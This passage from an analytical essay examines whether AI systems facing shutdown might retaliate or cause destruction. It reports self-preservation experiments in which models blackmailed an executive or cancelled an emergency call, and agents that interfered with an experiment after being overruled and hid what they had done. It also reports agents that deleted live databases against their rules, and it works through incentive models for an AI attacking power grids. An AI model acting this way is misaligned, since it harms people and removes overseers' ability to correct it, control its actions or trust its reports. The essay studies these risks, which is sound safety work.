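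Goldstein notes that an agreement about an off-switch is also an agreement about power, which makes compromise unusually hard. The same is true of an agreement about the AI's means to retaliate. Suppose the developers promise to leave the AI running if it gives up its access to the grids. If it does, it can't hold them to the promise. But while it keeps the access, they can't feel safe leaving it on.

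Goldstein also worries about how far a conflict would escalate once it started. Armies sometimes spare farms and homes, partly because the enemy could destroy theirs in return. An AI may have no farms, homes or civilians, so there may be nothing for people to spare in exchange. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. If AIs and humans have no shared customs about what is off limits, it is hard to see why either side would be that confident.

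### Spite and last gambles

The bargaining model assumes that both sides care only about their own share, but people often don't behave that way. In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Players regularly reject low offers, giving up money to punish someone who has treated them unfairly.

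At the last move in the shutdown game, a spiteful agent prefers to cause the harm, because it values the harm itself. Spite can also be useful, because people tend to make better offers to someone they know is vengeful. An AI wouldn't need spite to pursue most goals, but a language model might pick up the behaviour anyway from human writing, which contains many wronged characters who take revenge. A model that imitated one of them could carry out a pointless threat without any feelings about its shutdown.

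A desperate bid for survival can look like pointless destruction from outside. An AI might black out one city to prove that it can do worse, or black out everything because it sees a 1% chance that the confusion will stop the engineers in time. Political scientists say that leaders who prolong losing wars for similar reasons are "gambling for resurrection". The attack by the AI that had only a month left before its replacement was also a gamble of this kind.

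### Hitler's demolition order

On 19 March 1945, with Allied troops already across the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of transport links, communications, factories and supply depots inside Germany. Its stated purpose was to keep them out of enemy hands. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later described a different motive. According to Speer, Hitler said that if the war was lost, the German people were lost too, and that nobody had to worry about what they would need to survive.

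Much of the planned destruction never took place. Speer lobbied generals, industrialists and regional party leaders against it, and on 30 March Hitler gave Speer's ministry control over carrying out the order and allowed it to disable plants instead of demolishing them. Retreating troops still blew up many bridges. Historians treat the story of Speer's resistance with caution because he had an obvious interest in exaggerating it when on trial at Nuremberg. Local officials, factory managers and workers also had their own reasons not to carry out the destruction.

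Hitler had almost nothing left to lose when he gave the order, and he killed himself six weeks later. The people who would have had to lay the explosives expected to go on living in Germany and to need its bridges and power stations. In the earlier calculation, *w* was close to zero or negative for Hitler and large for nearly everyone he depended on.

An AI with direct control of grid equipment wouldn't need anyone's help to destroy the grids. If it did need help from people, or from other AI systems that expected to keep running, their refusal might save the grids, as refusal saved some German factories. Copies of the same AI would be less likely to refuse if the developers planned to delete all of them at once.

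This is one famous case, and most defeated governments surrender without trying to wreck their own countries. The case makes it hard to argue that nobody would choose destruction after defeat, but it is very weak evidence of how often an AI would.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to change the incentives before a stand-off begins. They describe the present situation as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If both sides ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had ignored each other.

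Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. In their example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 for obeying, compared with 1,000 for attacking, while humans keep 3,500. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could no longer give the AI the 1,000 or more that it needs and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment leaves humans with less.

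They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. They could enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI sells medical research for computing time, and both sides would gain from the exchange. Over many years these gains would far exceed what either side could seize in a war. Peace would then be a stable outcome, though mutual attack would remain one too if each side expected it from the other.

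The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time on legal work. They think this could keep trade worthwhile long after AIs have overtaken people at every task, but accept that trade could stop being worthwhile, for example if AIs came to need the energy that keeps people alive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to argue that such a partnership won't last once AI is far more capable than people.

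Another objection is that property would help a misaligned AI become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, AIs in the middle range of power would attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. But humans might have no chance of winning a later conflict. To guard against this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models humans choosing whether to trust an AI or strike first. In this model, conflict is the only equilibrium whenever the AI's incentive to fight is zero or more, so rights would have to make fighting worse for the AI than not fighting.

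Retaliation raises a more basic problem, because an AI about to be shut down for good has nothing to gain from future trade. The same problem affects Salib and Goldstein's suggestion of an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. This might well deter an AI that hoped to rule, because it would need the chips, but an AI about to be shut down has no use for them.

A doomed AI can be deterred only if it stands to lose something that will outlast it. Trustees could hold its earnings in a fund and spend them on its goals after its shutdown, or the developers could store its weights and leave open the possibility of running it again. If the AI valued the fund at even 0.05, and causing a blackout in retaliation would wipe the fund out, doing nothing would be worth 0.05 more to the AI than retaliating. This would work only if the AI believed that people would keep the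 promise when it could no longer hold them to it. It would not deter an AI spiteful enough to value the damage at more than 0.05.

### What models did when they faced replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments that tested how AI systems react to the prospect of replacement. It was looking for behaviour it called "agentic misalignment". *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the design. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it that afternoon and install a new system. It also reads that Kyle is having an affair. In some versions, other emails show that colleagues have tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

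Most of the models tested then tried to blackmail Kyle. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Salib reports that no model resorted to blackmail in control versions without the threat of replacement. Some models blackmailed Kyle even when the new system would share their goals. In one run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify that the goals were shared, although written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acted.

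A more extreme scenario trapped Kyle in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, and it had information that Kyle would die if it did. According to Salib, the models cancelled the call about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The software developer Willison gives a figure of 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

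Anthropic called this last set-up "extremely contrived". According to Fortune, the researchers also said that they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer other options. Some models may have realised they were being tested. Salib points out that this isn't very reassuring, because models that suspected a test behaved better than those that didn't.

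These experiments tested harm that a model does to avoid replacement, and none tested destruction after replacement had become certain. The 96% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4 made a threat while Kyle still had time to give in. It doesn't measure how often the model would have exposed the affair after Kyle had refused and the wipe was certain. Cancelling the emergency call goes beyond a threat, but it removes the person who was going to order the wipe, so the model still stands to gain.

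To test whether a model facing certain shutdown would do harm that can't help it or its goals, researchers would have to tell it that the wipe has begun and can't be stopped, then leave it able to do such harm. They could compare its behaviour with that of a model in the same position that isn't facing a wipe. If the model facing the wipe did more harm, neither self-preservation nor bargaining could explain the difference. The blackmail rates don't allow a confident prediction, because a model that blackmails purely to survive should stop once survival is impossible, while one acting out a revenge story might not.

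*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the story explanation. The researchers investigated why the Claude 4 models had behaved so badly. They concluded that most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so it did not fully cover their work as agents with tools. They think that where the training fell short, Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

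Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, used alone, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. However, good results on the test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

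Newer models still act against their users in other settings. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models into a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and its team had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but almost always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates aren't a ranking of the models. The agents that interfered were trying to stop the experiment, which they could still do after being overruled.

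Lynch and colleagues also describe an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to make him reverse the decision, which he could still have done. If the agent had known that the rejection was final, the same post would have been retaliation.

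## Goals that do not depend on the AI's survival

An AI that retaliates has lost something it wanted, or is about to. Other AIs could cause the same blackout without any grievance, because their goals don't require them to survive it.

Most people fear death whatever their plans are. An AI might pick up a similar fear from human writing, but an AI that cares only about its goal would keep itself running only because that makes success more likely. The value it places on survival is therefore its chance of success if it keeps running minus its chance if it stops. If the goal does not depend on the AI's survival, this difference is zero.

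This changes the earlier comparison between attacking and waiting. There, *q*, the chance that the AI achieves its goal by attacking, was only 0.02 because the AI would probably not outlive the grids. Suppose instead that the AI wants to close down an industry that needs electricity. Its survival no longer affects *q*, which might now be 0.80. If patient lobbying has a 0.10 chance of working, the AI attacks. It depends on power plants and chip factories as much as any other AI does, but that gives it no reason to wait.

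The AI can have some reason to survive and still choose a blackout that shuts it down. Survivors might rebuild the industry, and an AI that was still running could stop them. If surviving would raise its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.95, it would go to some trouble to survive. But if it had to choose between the blackout and its survival, it would choose the blackout, because its chance of success would be 0.80 rather than 0.10.

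Most goals that do not depend on the AI's survival are harmless. An AI that has to translate a contract by five o'clock has little reason to resist being switched off at six, and it does not need to cause a blackout to finish the translation. Such a goal is dangerous only when it requires destruction, or when destruction is the easiest way to achieve it.

### Goals an AI can leave behind

A deadline can make an AI's later existence worthless to it. Suppose an AI has to keep a region's carbon emissions below a limit for the calendar year, and by mid-December it is about to fail. A blackout that takes months to repair would keep emissions down until the 31st. The AI's own data centre would lose power too, but the goal doesn't depend on anything that happens after December.

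In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) explain why an AI may keep pursuing goals other than shutdown after it has almost certainly achieved them. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips might make a million and be 99.999% sure that it has enough. It can still become slightly more certain by making more, so it goes on using resources. They call this entrenchment, and think a goal such as making the paperclips before 2024 is less prone to it, at least if the AI is sure of the date.

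An AI might also have a reason to entrench itself when a single act could complete its goal. Wrecking the power grids might close an industry in one night, but the AI would still have a reason to stay around and check if it wanted to be certain of success, rather than being content with a good chance of it.

An AI might also leave the work to copies that share its goal, so it could take risks that would get it caught. But a blackout across several continents would shut down the copies too. The AI would accept that only if others who didn't need the power grids, such as human followers, could take up its goal.

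If the goal is destruction itself, the AI needs to survive only while there is more to destroy. The most extreme version of this goal therefore gives it the strongest reason to protect itself. An AI that wanted every human dead would still have much left to do after a blackout, while one that wanted to punish a single country might consider its goal achieved.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

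*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to think that most goals do depend on survival. Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. They keep the map of states fixed, shuffle the rewards, and examine how the optimal policy changes.

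Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states: shut down, in room A or in room B. The rewards for these states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1% of the possible orders.

Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, using "most" in this sense of counting shuffles. In one of their examples, Pac-Man will die if he goes left. Most reward functions favour going right, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

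The shutdown result assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a deadline. Another theorem by Turner and colleagues covers impatient agents, but it requires symmetries between states, and real environments seldom have these. They also conjecture, without proof, that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

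The theorems do not rule out goals that are indifferent to the AI's survival. An AI that wants an industry closed gives the same reward to "industry closed, AI running" and "industry closed, AI off". Shuffling rewards at random would rarely produce this match, but AI developers don't choose rewards that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

Thorstad argues that the theorems fall far short of showing that AIs are likely to disempower humanity. That conclusion needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue things such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown is much less extreme, and an AI might do it to keep helping people.

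Thorstad also reverses the counting argument. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. Because Dreamland has so many states, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If AIs behaved this way, people could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever AI would instead realise that counting sheep forever is much like being shut down, then the number of states does not determine its choice.

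A defender of the theorems could reply that only states an AI might care about should count, and that the outside world has far more of those than Dreamland does. That reply requires knowing what AIs are likely to care about, which we can't learn by shuffling rewards.

Thorstad's third objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her isn't good by luck, even though there are hundreds of worse things they could do to her. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, adds a "wise fool" problem, which is that the models treat AIs as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against it.

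Turner shares some of these doubts. On the website turntrout, Turner says that the 2019 paper wrongly treats reward as the thing a trained AI aims for, and recommends a 2022 sequel written with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The sequel no longer assumes that agents act optimally. Its results require only that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the agent towards many outcomes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites another extension, in which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

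These extensions are a good answer to the complaint that real AIs aren't optimal, but they don't show why avoiding shutdown would lead an AI to disempower humanity. Thorstad's criticism also weakens the reassuring argument that an AI wouldn't wreck its own power supply, because that argument assumes the AI wants to avoid shutdown. The theorems can't support that assumption if they don't show what trained AIs will want.

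### An AI that wants to be switched off

One of Thorstad's examples is an agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs like this. Shutdown would be the AI's only final goal, and its designers would place obstacles in the way so that it had to do useful work first.

For example, the developers could lock the off-button in a safe and let the AI use it after completing enough tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off. The developers would then discover that it could hack, and no one would be harmed. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire. They also think such an AI would be less prone to entrenchment. It can't keep checking its work after it has shut down, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because it has to be on to believe anything.

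In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues objected that an AI whose goal is to be shut down would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, because people can turn the AI off and design the next version better. Their example is an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but starts producing disturbing images to get itself switched off. They suggest that misbehaviour could lead to a slow shutdown, in which the AI loses most of its computing power but isn't quite off.

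This reply works for disturbing images, but people can't learn from a mistake that ruins them. An AI could switch itself off by causing a blackout. It wouldn't need to if it could reach its off-button, but the proposal depends on keeping the button out of reach. Suppose the AI thinks its operators will keep their side of the deal with probability 0.95, and that wrecking the power grids would shut it down with probability 0.99. If it cares only about being shut down, it will wreck the grids.

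To prevent this, the designers have to make cooperation a more reliable way for the AI to get shut down than any harmful method it can find. That seems feasible for an AI that draws animals and very hard for one that runs a continent's electricity. Goldstein and Robinson mention similar dangers in their footnotes. An AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population, and one that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world so that none of them could ever run again.

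They also consider an AI that worries it will get only one attempt at shutdown, and so disempowers humanity first to prevent interference. They think that simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. If people noticed the plan in time to stop it, they could also let the AI shut down. They would lose only its services, which is much less than they would lose by giving in to the AI in the stand-offs in the previous section.

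*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a more general reason for caution. It proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. According to the paper, more patient agents will give up more. In the earlier calculations, patience made an AI that wanted to survive less likely to attack, but it could make a shutdown-seeking AI more willing to carry out a long and demanding plan to get itself switched off.

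### Amodei's destructive states of mind

The AIs discussed so far have had simple goals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that real models are messier. He rejects both the idea that AIs will only ever do what people ask and the idea that training inevitably produces power-seekers. He thinks the second idea assumes an AI that pursues only one narrow goal. In his view, real models pick up many humanlike characters from the writing they learn from, and later training selects among those characters more than it installs a new goal.

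Amodei thinks a model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals or have driven species to extinction. It might also conclude that it is in a video game that it can win only by defeating all the other players, or develop a personality that people would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a human. Amodei writes that "none of these are power-seeking, exactly."

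The moral conclusion is the clearest case of a goal that does not depend on the AI's survival, because the animals would be just as safe from people if the AI were gone. The video game is harder to classify. Under Carlsmith's definition, an AI that only wanted to win games and wrongly believed it was in one would be mistaken rather than misaligned. It might also protect its power supply to be the last player left, unless it expected a new game to begin. An AI with an unstable personality might have no lasting goal, in which case its behaviour belongs with the reckless and incoherent actions in the next section.

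Amodei doesn't claim that any one of these states of mind is likely. He argues that training produces many strange behaviours, that some will be coherent and persistent, and that some will be destructive. Later in the essay, when discussing human misuse, he notes that people with the skill to release a plague usually have good careers and a lot to lose. An AI with one of these states of mind could have the same skill but no fear of losing anything.

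In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that writers imagined an AI with a single goal only because it was easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would behave the same way because power helps with nearly all of them. Mowshowitz also expects psychological quirks to disappear as AIs become more capable. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, complains that Amodei dismisses opposing arguments as too theoretical and expects critics to prove that AI will destroy the world before developers change course.

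If Mowshowitz is right about quirks, unstable personalities are a danger mainly in the next few generations of models. The danger from the moral conclusion could last longer, because greater capability might only make an AI better at acting on it.

Yudkowsky's point about multiple goals is a better reason to expect that few AIs will destroy themselves. An AI with a hundred goals probably has some that require it to still exist next year. It would then give up its existence only for a goal that outweighed all of those combined. Some people, though not most, hold moral convictions that strongly.

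### Training that produces harmful answers

Amodei has some evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where it could. Claude cheated, and according to Amodei it then decided that it was a "bad person" and began behaving destructively in other ways.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues add in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the answers didn't warn of the flaws and that the users hadn't asked for insecure code.

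The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. None of these answers could have helped the model survive or gain power.

It is hard to imagine that slightly different schooling would have made a decent person enjoy robbing the old lady in Thorstad's example. But training on 6,000 bad coding examples made a well-behaved model sometimes recommend killing everyone. A model's good values may therefore depend more on the details of its training than Thorstad's comparison with people suggests. However, the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, and a developer would normally try to keep such examples out.

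The effect varies a great deal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found more misalignment in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance than in models trained on insecure code, and slightly more when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested six models trained on harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversations, and only one was clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers.

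Dubiński and colleagues found that adding ordinary conversations to the training data can hide misalignment without removing it. They mixed insecure code with harmless chat and asked the models standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python text, as in the insecure code examples, the rate rose to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rate in that format was 43.3%.

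In another experiment, researchers trained models on recipes that contained poison only when the dish was fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

These results complicate Anthropic's remedy for the cheating experiment. During training, the company began telling Claude that cheating was allowed, so that Claude could cheat without concluding that it was itself bad. Amodei says this solved the problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested the same idea on several sets of bad examples. They found that it prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but instructions resembling the one used in training could still bring them out. This effect was weaker but still present under conditions closer to Anthropic's own training.

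Researchers also disagree about how easily good training can reverse the damage. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that further training restored a misaligned model to good behaviour, whatever stage of the bad training it had reached. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training on good and bad financial advice, and 40 good examples initially seemed enough to repair a model and protect it against more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the quick recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

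A single rate of misalignment can also be misleading. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen sets of examples and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall rate sometimes misbehaved in very different ways. A model that gives bad answers 20% of the time may mostly be flattering users or inventing facts, neither of which would lead it to cause a continent-wide blackout.

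### Whether a harmful aim would last

An AI can recommend eradicating humanity in a single answer, but to break into the power grids of several continents, it would need to keep the same aim through weeks of work. In these experiments, researchers mostly scored single replies to short prompts.

A 20% rate of harmful answers could arise in two ways. Each answer might have a one-in-five chance of being harmful, regardless of the answers before it. A ten-step plan that needs the harmful aim at every step would then succeed about one time in ten million. Alternatively, the model might settle into a character at the start of each conversation, and that character might be harmful in one conversation out of five. One attempt in five would then keep the harmful aim throughout, however many steps the plan had. A test with a single question would give the same result in both cases.

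The cause of emergent misalignment therefore matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and related work attribute it to a misaligned "persona", a character that bad training strengthens. Such a character might carry over from one task to the next. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal activity before the bad training to measure how similar each test question was to the bad training examples. Across twelve combinations of model and training set, less similar questions tended to get less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73.

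If Li and colleagues are right, the steps of a long plan should often interrupt an AI's harmful aim. An AI attacking the grids would have to read manuals, write emails and navigate unfamiliar networks, and much of this would be unlike the training that made it misaligned. But an agent that does everything by writing code might rarely leave the setting that triggers its misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues brought the bad behaviour back just by requesting Python formatting.

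Li and colleagues also tested a model that they instructed to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it. Unlike the fine-tuned models, it didn't give less harmful answers as the questions moved further from the bad examples. A model that takes on a villain's role from its instructions or from a story might therefore be more dangerous in long plans than one fine-tuned on insecure code.

Amodei expects coherence to increase as developers train models for longer tasks. This is already happening, since current agents often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more. But this training teaches a model to keep pursuing the goal its user gave it, and it isn't clear that the model would pursue a stray harmful aim as persistently. It might even lose that aim sooner, because it keeps returning to the assigned task.

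Researchers could test whether a harmful aim lasts by giving fine-tuned agents a job that takes several days, with an opportunity to do harm each day. If the agents that did harm on Monday were much more likely than the others to do it again on Thursday, the aim would be lasting. If Monday's behaviour did not predict Thursday's, long plans would be far less of a worry. The researchers would also need to track how the agents used any notes they left for themselves, since a harmful plan written on Monday could guide an agent on Thursday even if the original impulse had gone.

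How long a harmful aim lasts matters much less if operators have already put the AI in charge of the power grids. The AI doesn't need to break into any networks, so an aim that lasted ten minutes might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

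## Reckless and mistaken actions

An AI that already runs the power grids could black out several continents without wanting to harm anyone. Its operators might ask it to install new control software at every substation, and the software might crash everywhere at once.

The AI would be reckless if it knew about this risk and disregarded it, and mistaken if it falsely believed the installation was safe. Suppose it can install the software tonight or wait a week while engineers test it. Its operators value finishing tonight at 1, finishing next week at 0.95 and a blackout at −1,000,000. The true chance that installing tonight causes a blackout is one in a thousand. Installing tonight is therefore worth about −999 to the operators, so they would want the AI to wait.

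A reckless AI might know the odds but value a blackout at only −10. It rates installing tonight at about 0.989, which is more than 0.95, so it goes ahead. A mistaken AI might share all the operators' values but put the chance of a blackout at one in a billion. It rates installing tonight at about 0.999, so it also goes ahead.

Under Carlsmith's definition, only the reckless AI is misaligned. Its goals are ordinary, but it gives the blackout far too little weight. The mistaken AI made an error, like the trading system that bought a falling share.

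Reckless and mistaken actions are harder to tell apart when the AI could have checked its belief and didn't. Acting on a wrong belief loses the operators about 1,000 units of value. If reading the manual loses them 0.001 units, the AI should read it whenever it sees more than a one-in-a-million chance that it is wrong. An AI that skips the manual is therefore either extremely confident that it is right or not very concerned about blackouts, and its operators may never learn which.

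### The hot mess hypothesis

Both of these AIs pursue a stable goal. But in 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that very capable AIs may often fail by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't consistently serve any goal. Sohl-Dickstein had asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent something seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second.

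Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose an AI should set a generator to 50 megawatts. If it chooses 60 every time, its average squared error is 100, all of it from bias. If it chooses 40 half the time and 60 the other half, its average squared error is still 100, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

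The researchers used related formulas for questions whose answers aren't numbers. Their tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times. When asked one of the questions about disconnection repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

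The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because hard questions require more reasoning. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. The comparison doesn't entirely settle the matter, because a long chain of reasoning from any model can make more of the wrong answers look plausible.

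The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions than smaller ones did, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as inconsistent or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved more at learning the goal than at reaching it reliably.

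In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues say that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Almost by definition, the AI would gain nothing from such an accident. The accident is also hard to classify as reckless or mistaken, since the AI may have had the right goal and beliefs but failed to act on them.

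### What incoherence leaves out

RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. It measures what kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever go wrong, yet at least 99.9% of its error would be "incoherent". Such a model could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time.

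RobertM also thinks that the paper's abstract emphasises the few results in which larger models were less coherent, and that the small models in the imitation task failed because they lacked ability, so their failure is not evidence of what a superintelligent AI would want. In a reply, the researchers' side accepted part of this criticism, conceding that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing, especially the blog post, had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

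The same reply points out that the study didn't measure whether a model's errors *within* one attempt resemble each other. The model from the previous section, which settles into a harmful character in one conversation out of five, would therefore score as highly incoherent, even though it could follow a harmful plan throughout each of those conversations.

Hägele and colleagues still expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing and models become very capable. For example, an AI that developers rewarded for finishing upgrades quickly might learn to be reckless every time. The tasks in their study, however, had clear right answers, so the models had little chance to learn a badly chosen goal.

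### Agents that deleted live data

AI agents have already caused small disasters. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on all changes to it, along with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty results and had broken an instruction to wait for human approval. It also wrote that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered it manually. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

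A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it had trouble with its login details. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent tried to solve the problem with an access token that someone had created for a limited purpose, but the token gave it broad powers over PocketOS's storage at the cloud company Railway. The agent used a single command to delete the volume that held both the live data and the backups. In Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the founder, Jer Crane, says that Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

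Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental companies lost bookings and some couldn't find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. At first, PocketOS's latest usable backup was months old. But within days Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported, and extended its deletion delay to cover commands sent by software.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If so, it was mistaken about what the command would do. But it also wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation and that its rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. This case resembles the earlier example of the unread manual, and we can't tell from the agent's account whether it was overconfident or careless.

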